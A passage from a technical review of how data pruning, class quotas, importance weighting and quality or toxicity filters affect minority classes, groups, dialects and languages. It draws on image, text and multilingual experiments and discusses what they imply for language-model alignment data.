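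easy class: Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

hard class: Φ(t − 1)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The cutoff with the lowest average error is about −0.17, where the classifier gets 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class wrong. Moving the cutoff to −0.33 makes both error rates 9.1%, which is the best possible result for whichever class does worse. The average error rises only from 8.5% to 9.1%.

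A developer who trains for average accuracy can still reach the second cutoff, −0.33, by changing the mix of data. Average error is lowest where the two curves cross, once each is scaled by its class's share of the data. At −0.33, each class's mean is 1.33 of its own standard deviations away, and the easy curve is twice as high as the hard one because it is half as wide. The scaled curves therefore cross there if the easy class has half as many examples as the hard class. For a budget of 50%, this means keeping a random third of the easy class and a random two thirds of the hard class.

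The selector could instead delete the most typical examples, those within a fixed distance of their class mean. Halving the data this way requires a distance of about 0.46. The selector then keeps 36% of the easy class and 64% of the hard class, which is very close to the ideal mix, yet the best cutoff stays at −0.17. All the deleted examples lie below −0.54 or above 0.54, so every example of both classes between those points remains, and moving the cutoff a little gains and loses exactly the same examples as before.

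| Training data | Easy class kept | Hard class kept | Easy class error | Hard class error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Random within each class, ideal mix | 33% | 67% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Most typical examples deleted | 36% | 64% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Random within each class, same mix as the row above | 36% | 64% | 8.3% | 9.5% |

When the selector deletes typical examples, the hard class's enrichment ratio is about 1.29, but its error doesn't change. An enrichment ratio above 1 therefore doesn't show that selection has helped a group. The effect also depends on which examples the selector keeps, both from that group and from the others.

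### Quotas based on class error

Vysogorets and colleagues turned the toy example into a practical method. In the example, the ideal mix depends on the spread of each class, which is hard to estimate for real images, so they use each class's error rate in its place. They train a preliminary network on all the data and measure its accuracy rₖ on held-out images of each class k. The fraction of class k to keep is then

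dₖ = d (1 − rₖ) / Z, with Z = Σₖ (1 − rₖ) Nₖ / N

where d is the overall budget, Nₖ is the size of class k and N is the size of the whole dataset. Within each class, the method keeps images at random.

For example, suppose two classes of equal size have accuracies of 90% and 60%, and the budget is 40%. The method keeps 16% of the first class and 64% of the second. With a budget of 70%, the formula gives 112% for the second class, so the method keeps all of that class and uses the rest of the budget on the first class, keeping 40% of it.

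Training on half of CIFAR-100, selected with the quotas, raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4% but lowered average accuracy from 70.0% to 63.7%. Most of that drop comes from halving the data, since random pruning alone lowered the average to 64.8%. Compared with random pruning, the quotas raised worst-class accuracy by about 15 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points.

When the experimenters kept the same class quotas but used GraNd instead of random choice to pick the images within each class, worst-class accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 30.1%. The hardest images in a class seem to be a poor substitute for a representative sample, as the toy example also suggests.

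The gains were smaller elsewhere. On half of TinyImageNet, worst-class accuracy rose from 17.8% to 20.0%, while average accuracy fell by about 10 points. Random pruning accounts for 8 of those points. On only 30% of CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy with the quotas was 34.3%, slightly lower than with the full dataset.

Vysogorets and colleagues also tested rare classes by making TinyImageNet unbalanced, with the largest class 2, 5 or 20 times the size of the smallest. Quotas with random selection consistently beat EL2N on average and worst-class performance. They also nearly always produced smaller gaps between classes than training on the whole unbalanced dataset.

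### Very small budgets

Keeping only the hardest images works especially badly when few images are kept. In *Coverage-Centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the 70% of CIFAR-10 images with the highest forgetting counts, and it reached 95.36% accuracy. When they kept only the top 10%, accuracy fell to 34.03%, compared with 79.04% for a random 10%.

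They explain the collapse by poor coverage, which they measure as the average distance from a test image to the nearest selected image:

AUC_pr(S) = E[min d(x, x′) over x′ in S]

Here x is a test image, S is the selected set, and d compares images in the internal representation of a network trained on all the data. Lower values mean better coverage. When 70% of the data was kept, selection by forgetting counts gave 0.492 and random selection gave 0.496. When 10% was kept, they gave 0.631 and 0.589. Easy images tend to lie in crowded regions, where most test images also lie, so a selector that keeps only hard images can empty those regions.

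Zheng and colleagues propose spreading the budget across difficulty levels. Their method first discards a chosen fraction of the hardest images, many of which may have wrong labels. It then splits the range of scores into bands of equal width and gives each band an equal share of the budget, starting with the band that has the fewest images. Any budget that a small band can't use passes to the others.

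Suppose four bands contain 700, 200, 80 and 20 images, and the budget is 100 images. The method takes all 20 images from the smallest band, then 26, 27 and 27 from the others, so it keeps only about 4% of the largest band. On CIFAR-10, this method reached 85.7% accuracy with a tenth of the data.

This helps overall accuracy but doesn't guarantee coverage of small groups. Each band contains images with similar scores, so a rare group with ordinary scores would fall in a crowded band and keep about 4% of its examples. The coverage measure has a similar weakness because it averages over test images, most of which are common. Zheng and colleagues also left out images that the full-data network misclassified when they plotted the curves behind the measure, treating those images as outliers.

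### Minority groups within a class

Waterbirds, a standard test of performance on small groups, is closer to the case of rare users. It contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, and 95% of the training pictures of each kind of bird show it on the matching background. Networks often learn to recognise the background instead of the bird, and then misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

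When Vysogorets and colleagues applied their quotas to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy improved significantly, whether they chose images within groups at random or by EL2N. With random choice, the quotas did about as well as specialised methods that train on the full dataset. Average accuracy fell sharply at budgets of 40% or less, but only when they weighted the groups by their shares of the training data, which gives the two minority groups very little weight. By unweighted accuracy on the more balanced test set, the quotas still did well compared with other methods.

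Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five data-selection scores on ten datasets with misleading cues. They balanced the classes as far as possible so that differences between groups wouldn't simply reflect differences between classes. On Waterbirds, keeping a random 40% of the images gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.2%. Keeping the 40% with the highest EL2N scores raised it to 74.6%, because birds on the wrong background tend to be hard to classify. Keeping the 40% with the lowest scores cut it to 30.2%. Random selection with group sizes as equal as possible gave 83.3%, but this method requires group labels.

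Keeping the hardest examples by EL2N beat random selection on worst-group accuracy in six of the ten datasets, tied in one and lost in three. Keeping the easiest examples did worse than random selection in nine of the ten.

The advantage of hard examples also disappeared when the selector kept little of the data, below about 10% on Waterbirds and 40% on some other datasets. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group and varied only which ones. Choosing the hardest examples in each group worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. This agrees with the CIFAR-100 finding that balancing the number of examples per class helps less when the selector keeps only the hardest cases.

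Shrinking the training set can by itself hurt minority groups. Networks trained on very small random subsets of Waterbirds kept a high average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

Scores that measure distance in a pretrained network's representation were less likely to remove a minority group by accident, though they didn't protect it either. On the more realistic datasets, these scores differed little between minority and majority groups. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that selecting by them left the groups in roughly the same proportions as random selection did.

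### Gaps that pruning didn't cause

Accuracy can differ widely between classes even before pruning. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained networks on the full CIFAR datasets, where every class has the same number of images. On CIFAR-10, the networks recognised 89% of cats, compared with 95% of images overall. On CIFAR-100, they recognised 95% of motorcycles but only 51% of boys. A large gap after pruning is therefore weak evidence against a pruning score unless the experiment also reports the gap before pruning.

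Pukowski and Osmani then removed the easiest images from easy classes and added computer-generated images to hard ones. When they added only the hardest generated images, the gap between easy and hard classes narrowed from 4.3 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100, without lowering overall accuracy. Duplicating existing images made little difference.

The networks achieved this improvement by assigning more images to the hard classes, so they found more of the true members but also made more false identifications. Worst-class accuracy doesn't show these false identifications because it counts only how many true members the network finds. The quotas based on class error may have the same side effect, since they also shift the training data towards hard classes.

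In other recent work on images and 3D objects, average accuracy was also a poor guide to what happened in individual classes. *UNSEEN* (2025) found that the spread of accuracy between classes grew rapidly as an entropy-based score removed more data. The spread stayed smaller when the scores came from networks that hadn't trained on the examples they were scoring. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) found that, in 3D object datasets where some classes are much rarer than others, scores from a trained classifier correlated strongly with class size, so a selector that uses them may partly be selecting by rarity. *RCAP* (2026) argues that two leading methods that change the selected subset during training overlook worst-group accuracy.

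### Pruning data and pruning networks

In machine learning, "pruning" also means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. This can also hurt weak groups. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) found that under-represented and complex classes lost the most accuracy when networks shrank, even after accounting for their accuracy beforehand. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), lightly pruning a speech-recognition model reduced its overall error rate by 2% but raised it by 3% for Black speakers. With the heaviest pruning, errors rose by 54% for White speakers and 134% for Native Hawaiian speakers.

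These results from smaller networks resemble those from data pruning, but the cause is different. A smaller network has less capacity to store what it learned, while a smaller dataset gives the network less to learn from, so we can't use evidence about one to settle questions about the other.

### From image classes to language models

The closest evidence from large-scale pretraining concerns models that match images with captions. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one such model on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, and another on half of that collection after removing near-duplicates. The two models' scores on six standard tests differed by less than half a percentage point.

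The effects on groups were mixed. Slyman and colleagues tested how accurately the models recognised 52 kinds of people, mostly by occupation, and compared the results between groups. The average gap between masculine-looking and feminine-looking people grew from 10.4 to 11.3 points, and the largest gap for any occupation grew from 30.3 to 34.6. For lighter and darker skin, the average gap grew but the largest one shrank. Gaps between age groups narrowed slightly. The researchers didn't train a model on a random half of the data, so their comparison can't separate the effect of deduplication from that of having less data.

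Dharmasiri and colleagues used ten datasets, and the results for the image datasets carried over poorly to the two text datasets. CivilComments contains online comments, and MultiNLI contains sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The text classifier was BERT, a small language model by current standards.

| Worst-group accuracy at a 40% budget | Random | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N | Random, balanced by group |
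|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |

On both text datasets, the weakest group scored about 14 points lower when training kept the hardest examples than when it used a random selection. Even balancing the groups gave a lower result than random selection. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule for text, but they are a reason not to assume that a remedy developed on photographs will work for alignment data.

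Most image-pruning methods keep examples that the network finds hard, while many filters for alignment data keep responses that another model rates highly. If ordinary, fluent examples get the best ratings, these filters may act more like pruning methods that keep the easiest images, and those methods usually hurt minority groups. But a highly rated response to an unusual request could be hard for the model being trained, so the comparison is only suggestive.

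Losing every example of a group probably does less damage in alignment training than in the CIFAR experiments. An image classifier can't learn to recognise a class it has never seen, but a language model may already have learned during pretraining how to answer a rare request. It is less likely to have learned a developer's particular rules that way, such as how to handle a rare kind of dangerous request.

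Safety training may face the same trade-off between identifying more true members of a class and wrongly including more non-members. Adding refusal examples for a rare harm could help the model recognise that harm, but could also make it refuse more harmless requests that resemble it. A test that measures only how often the model catches harmful requests would miss those extra refusals.

Quotas are also harder to apply to language models. Vysogorets and colleagues needed a class label for every training image and enough held-out images to estimate each class's error. Alignment examples often aren't labeled by the user's dialect or the type of harm, and open-ended answers have no single correct class to count errors against. A group with five examples can't spare many for validation. Even with five validation cases, each mistake would change the estimated error rate by 20 percentage points,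 which could greatly change the group's quota.

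## Can importance weighting protect small groups instead?

Quotas protect a small group by discarding other groups' examples. A developer can instead keep all the data and make the small group's examples count more. This works well in simple statistical models, but in large neural networks the effect can disappear if training goes on long enough.

### How to set the weights

The simplest rule gives each example a weight equal to the inverse of its group's frequency. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, write the resulting loss as

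L(θ) = E[ℓ(x, y; θ) / p_g]

where p_g is the fraction of the training data that comes from the example's group, g. Suppose a pool of 1,000 examples includes 10 from a minority group. Each minority example gets a weight of 100 and every other example gets about 1.01, so each group's weights add up to 1,000. These are the importance weights for a target population in which the two groups are equally common.

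Equal totals don't guarantee equal results, because one group may be harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, therefore adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the model with the lowest value of

max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version that suits large networks. It starts with the same weight q_g for every group and repeats four steps.

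1. Pick a group at random, then an example from that group.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η controls how fast the weights change.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the model, with a step proportional to q_g.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. If the losses never changed, the harder group's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.69 after ten updates for each group, and to 0.98 after fifty. In practice, training on the harder group lowers its loss, and its weight stops growing once its loss is no longer the higher of the two.

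This can go wrong if one group is hard for any model to serve, because that group then gets nearly all the weight. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) suggests blending each group's data with data from the whole population, so that everyone keeps some influence.

*FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) changes the make-up of each batch, the small set of examples used for a single update. In the simplest case, it compares two groups' losses after each pass through the data, then raises the batch share of the group with the higher loss by a fixed step and lowers the other group's share by the same amount. Drawing example i with probability pᵢ has the same average effect as weighting its loss by pᵢ, so FairBatch is also a form of reweighting.

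FairBatch is designed to equalize performance across groups, which a model can achieve partly by getting worse for the better-served group. Group DRO allows one group's performance to fall only if that helps the worst-off group.

### What the weights cost

Uneven weights make training noisier. The effective sample size measures how much:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

With 10 minority examples among 1,000, weighted so that the two groups count equally, this gives

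n_eff = 2,000² / (10 × 100² + 990 × 1.01²) ≈ 40

If losses vary about as much in both groups, the weighted average loss across all 1,000 examples is as noisy as an unweighted average of 40 examples. Smaller weights add much less noise.

| Minority group's share of the total weight | Weight of a minority example relative to the others | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no weighting) | 1 | 1,000 |
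| 4.5% | 4.7 | 890 |
| 10% | 11 | 550 |
| 25% | 33 | 147 |
| 50% | 99 | 40 |

Raising the minority's share to 4.5%, the best share of the data in the earlier 99-to-1 example, reduces the effective sample size by only about a tenth. At 50%, each of the ten minority examples carries 5% of the total weight, so a single wrong label can do real damage.

Weights also add no information about the minority group. Abernethy and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a model can perform on future cases than on its training data. That limit depends on the size of the smallest group, which remains ten examples however they are weighted.

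Developers can apply weights by multiplying the loss or by showing the model some examples more often. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods are equivalent when every update uses all the data, but that multiplying the loss is noisier when updates use small batches. The paper estimates the noise as Σ q_g²/p_g, where p_g is the group's share of the pool and q_g is its share of the total weight. In the example above, this is about 25, which equals the pool size divided by the effective sample size.

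Li and colleagues also trained translation models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. Showing the Romanian pairs more often taught the model Romanian faster than giving their loss more weight, although both methods eventually reached the same loss on held-out text. In a similar test with French in place of Czech, heavy repetition made the model overfit the Romanian data.

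### Weights that fade

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They gave the two classes relative weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, these weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship.

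The networks had also learned similar boundaries. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same weights but different random starting points. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which probably raises it a little.)

Byrd and Lipton saw the same fading in small fully connected networks and in BERT, which they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. In residual networks, a deeper design for images, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 passes, but not when they removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network.

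L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Even with L2 regularisation, the developer loses control over what the importance weights mean, because their effect now depends on the size of an unrelated penalty.

Weighting also failed to correct class imbalance, one of its standard uses. When Byrd and Lipton removed many images of one class and weighted the loss to compensate, the trained networks still favoured the larger class.

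*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated parts of this work with weights from 128:1 to 1:128. The weights' effect on cat and dog predictions had disappeared after about 230 passes through the training data. L2 regularisation restored some of it when the classes were the same size, but made no difference when they were unbalanced. The study is small, with three runs per setting, but it supports the main finding.

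### Why fitting the data removes the effect

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. Suppose a linear classifier gives each training example a margin mᵢ, which is positive when the classification is correct, and the loss is exp(−margin). If c is the overall scale of the parameters, the weighted loss is

Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−c mᵢ) = Σᵢ exp(−c mᵢ + log wᵢ)

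Once the classifier gets every training example right, all the margins are positive and a larger c always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing c while log wᵢ stays the same. A weight of 256 adds about 5.5 to the exponent, which has the same effect as a margin difference of 5.5 when c is 1, but only 0.055 when c is 100.

Eventually the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. The classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

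The weights do affect how quickly the classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution. Xu, Ye and Ruan prove that after t steps its distance from that solution is at most proportional to 1/log t, with a constant that depends on the weights. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, so the weights' effect can fade very slowly.

The weights keep their effect if the model can't fit all the data. Suppose that, for a certain request, 990 people prefer reply A and 10 prefer reply B, and the model can't tell who is asking. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the model's best estimate of the chance that someone prefers B is 1% without weights. If the weights make the two groups count equally, the best estimate is 50%, however long training lasts.

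L2 regularisation works by stopping c from growing indefinitely. Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) finds that weights work better with losses that shrink polynomially as the margin m grows. With a loss of 1/m², a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 16, whatever the scale of the parameters. But language models usually train on cross-entropy, whose exponential tail means the effect of the weights can fade.

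### Subsampling and stronger regularisation

Group DRO has a similar weakness. When a network fits all its training data, every group's training loss is close to zero, so no group stands out as needing help. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

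Regularisation improved accuracy for the smallest group only when combined with group DRO, and reduced it under ordinary training. With standard settings, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. An L2 penalty a thousand times the usual size lowered this to 37.8% for ordinary training and raised it to 86.7% for group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect, giving 25.0% for ordinary training and 88.3% for group DRO.

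For BERT on the MultiNLI sentence pairs, a stronger L2 penalty didn't help, but group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%. Fixed inverse-frequency weights did slightly worse than no weights (64.8% against 66.4%), apparently because they overemphasized the rare group.

Subsampling, which discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, works even without strong regularisation. In the 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues used inverse-frequency weights on CelebA and found that worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the smallest network to over 60% in large ones. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

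They suggest that a large network can predict hair colour from gender and memorise the few blond men who don't fit. Relying on the hair would mean memorising more examples, because hair colour is harder to detect. Upweighting the blond men doesn't add to the number of exceptions, so the network can still use gender and memorise them. Discarding most of the other images makes the exceptions a large part of the data, so using gender no longer reduces how much the network has to memorise.

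Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give a geometric reason. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two classes' closest examples. Larger samples tend to contain more extreme values. If both classes follow normal curves, the most extreme of 990 examples is typically about 3.2 standard deviations from its class's mean, compared with 1.5 for the most extreme of 10. The boundary therefore sits about 0.85 standard deviations too close to the small class. Cutting the large class to 10 examples removes this shift on average.

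If the values are spread evenly across a fixed range, a larger sample doesn't extend much further than a smaller one, and subsampling makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare subsampling with unweighted training, but Xu, Ye and Ruan's result implies that weighted training reaches the same boundary as unweighted training.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared the methods on two image and two text datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and picked the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The last column shows how much the average over the four datasets fell when they allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping.

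| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Change with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | −9.4 points |
| Equal group weights | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | −12.0 points |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | −1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | −10.3 points |

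With well-chosen settings, equal weights did about as well as subsampling. One reason may be that a short weighted run is a kind of subsampling. The best weighted run on CelebA stopped after about three passes, when it had drawn only 44% of the majority examples.

The choice of settings mattered a great deal. Even without weights, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 79.7%, about twice the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got with standard settings. But a developer needs group labels for the held-out data to choose settings this way.

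The case for subsampling is less clear for text, because group-balanced subsets did worse than random ones in Dharmasiri and colleagues' tests. This doesn't directly contradict the result from Idrissi and colleagues, who compared balanced subsets with training on all the data.

### Which case fits alignment training?

Alignment training is often too short for the effect of importance weights to fade. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to lose their effect. *MiniLingua* (2025) used a single pass for the instruction training of a small model for European languages.

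Many developers also train only a small add-on, known as a low-rank update, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This may stop the model from fitting its data perfectly, which would preserve the effect of the importance weights. But even a small add-on might memorise a few thousand examples.

When a dataset repeats some examples, the number of passes understates how often the model sees them. *MiniLingua* balanced its languages by repeating examples from the smaller ones until each language had the same number of tokens. If a language had a fiftieth of the data it needed, the model would see each of its examples about 50 times in a single pass. The model could then memorise those examples while seeing most others only once. Pruning creates a similar risk because a model can fit a small dataset more easily, especially if the developer uses the saved compute to train for more passes.

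Importance weights look most likely to lose their effect in preference training. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−Δr)), where Δr is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. This loss has the same exponential tail as the losses that Xu, Ye and Ruan studied. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, further training could weaken the effect of any weights. If people disagree about the same pair of responses, the model can't satisfy everyone, so the weights should continue to matter.

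Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied group weights to language-model alignment in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They combined group DRO with direct preference optimisation and trained models on opinion data from different groups around the world. Performance improved significantly for the worst-served groups. However, the prompts named the group, so the model could learn a different answer for each group. A deployed model can't do this unless it has information about the user's group.

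*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) applies group DRO to safety data. It addresses the concern that later fine-tuning on harmful examples makes a model forget some safety examples more easily than others. The easily forgotten examples are a minority, so the rest of the data outweighs them in an average loss.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary the importance weights in language-model alignment and track their effect over many passes through the data. The expectation that this effect lasts through short runs but fades in long ones still rests mainly on experiments with image classifiers and BERT.

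### Why pruning doesn't fade

The argument for fading requires every weight to be positive. A weight of 1/256 subtracts about 5.5 from the exponent, which a large enough c can make negligible. Pruning an example is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, which would subtract infinity. Further training can therefore restore the influence of an example with a low weight, but not of a pruned one.

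For the same reason, upweighting the remaining examples can't undo pruning. In the earlier case of a language that kept 40 of its 1,000 examples, giving those 40 a weight of 2.5 would bring the language's share of the data back to about 1%, but the other 960 would still be missing. If all 40 happen to be recipes, the model still isn't trained to write letters in that language. Lowering the weight of low-scoring examples is safer for rare groups than deleting them, but the developer then has to pay to train on them.

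## Which languages and dialects do quality filters remove?

It matters whose text a filter removes, because later weighting can't bring it back. Most of the evidence on languages and dialects comes from filtering before pretraining, because developers filter most heavily when they cut web pages down to a usable corpus. This evidence also bears on alignment, because pretraining can't make up for a small group's missing alignment examples if a filter has already removed that group's text.

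### English that resembles Wikipedia

For GPT-3, a 2020 language model, OpenAI used a classifier to select web pages that resembled a reference collection of Wikipedia articles, books and pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it favoured. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers cover similar subjects everywhere and each comes from a known place, so the researchers could compare each newspaper's average score with census data for its area.

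Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small when the others were held constant. The average score was one percentage point higher for each 14-point increase in the percentage of people living in urban areas, each 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with degrees, or each doubling of home values.

But these differences add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another is in a county that is 80% rural, in an area where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. With schools alike in other respects, the regression predicts a gap of about 11 percentage points:

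0.069 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.4 + 0.010 × log₂(8) ≈ 0.109

Together, the school and area features explained only 14% of the variation in scores between newspapers. Subject and style had larger effects. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using words like "I" or "you" subtracted 5. A filter like this can therefore disadvantage a group whose members more often write short, personal pieces about everyday life, even if their dialect doesn't affect the scores.

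The scores also didn't match other measures of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the scores far better than the marks did. Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction.

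Gururangan and colleagues measured the filter's scores but not which texts it removed, and they didn't train a language model, so their results can't show whether GPT-3 served rural students worse. They also didn't identify speakers of particular dialects, since they knew only where each school was.

More direct evidence on dialects comes from filters for offensive language. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier findings that word-list filters disproportionately remove text by and about minority groups. They also cite evidence on Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, whose ratings agree with those of annotators who tend to see African American dialects as more toxic. (Reward models can have dialect biases too, which matters when developers use them to filter preference data.)

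### Filters for harmful text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters for English pretraining data. Five detect harmful language, two with word lists and three with classifiers. The other two are quality filters like GPT-3's. One is trained to recognise text like Wikipedia, and the other to recognise text like OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts.

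They applied the filters to five samples of web pages, each with about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up in Wikidata, a public database. They divided these people into Western and "post-colonial", which includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives women's share of the mentions that remained. Before filtering, women's share was 21.5%.

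| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
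| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women more under-represented. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect on women's overall share is small. Even the Shutterstock list, which removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men, lowered women's share by only 0.3 percentage points. The quality filters had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, removing more mentions of men than of women.

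Some of the removals were probably intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. For men, the occupations in the removed text were much the same as in the full sample. A developer may be happy to remove pornography but not want to lose a large part of the training text about women.

Filters also differ in which harms they catch. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Quality filters were a poor substitute for either harm filter. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common in the remaining text.

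These figures describe the people a text mentions, most of whom are well known, not the people who wrote it. A news report about a Nigerian politician may be in standard British English, so the study can't show how much text in Nigerian English, or any other variety, a filter removes.

### Similarity to a multilingual target

Languages can compete directly for selection when a developer scores all of them against one target set. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) pretrained models with 124 million parameters on web pages in Chinese, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. In its main experiments, the models trained on about 6% of the text that the selector processed.

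One selector scored each document x by its similarity to the average of the target set V:

s(x) = cos(φ(x), φ̄(V))

Here φ(x) is the document's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and φ̄(V) is the mean embedding of the target examples. The other selector, DAiSy, learned during training which kinds of documents reduced the model's error on the target set.

Fan and Jaggi used three target sets: exam questions in all six languages, high-quality web pages, and a mixture of the two. The first two runs used text in its natural proportions, and the third used equal amounts of each language. The last column gives the average loss on held-out exam questions, where lower is better.

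| Target set | Chinese in the pool | Chinese chosen by similarity | Chinese chosen by DAiSy | Loss: random / similarity / DAiSy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 50.1% | 17.6% | about 80% | 3.526 / 3.517 / 3.500 |
| High-quality web pages | 50.1% | 0.1% | 25–30% | 3.526 / 3.607 / 3.244 |
| Mixture, balanced pool | 16.7% | 1.1% | 15.4%, rising to 31.5% | 3.443 / 3.626 / 3.185 |

With web pages as the target, the similarity selector removed nearly all the Chinese text, even though Chinese made up half of the pool. Even a common language can lose most of its text if its documents score just below the cutoff. In the balanced run, the same selector took 48.0% of its tokens from Portuguese, about 2.9 times the language's share of the pool. The model improved steadily in Portuguese but got much worse in the other five languages. Average loss was also higher than with random selection, so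 checking the exam questions would have revealed the problem.

A likely cause is the averaging of the target set. Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, that good documents in the five European languages all lie in the direction (1, 0), and that good Chinese documents lie in the direction (0, 1). A target set with equal numbers from each language has the average (5/6, 1/6). The similarity scores are then

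European document: 5 / √26 ≈ 0.98

Chinese document: 1 / √26 ≈ 0.20

A Chinese document scores 0.20 even if it is identical to one of the Chinese target examples. Including Chinese in the target set doesn't help much, because the selector compares documents with the average of the target examples rather than the closest one. LESS avoids this problem by using a document's maximum score over the parts of its target set.

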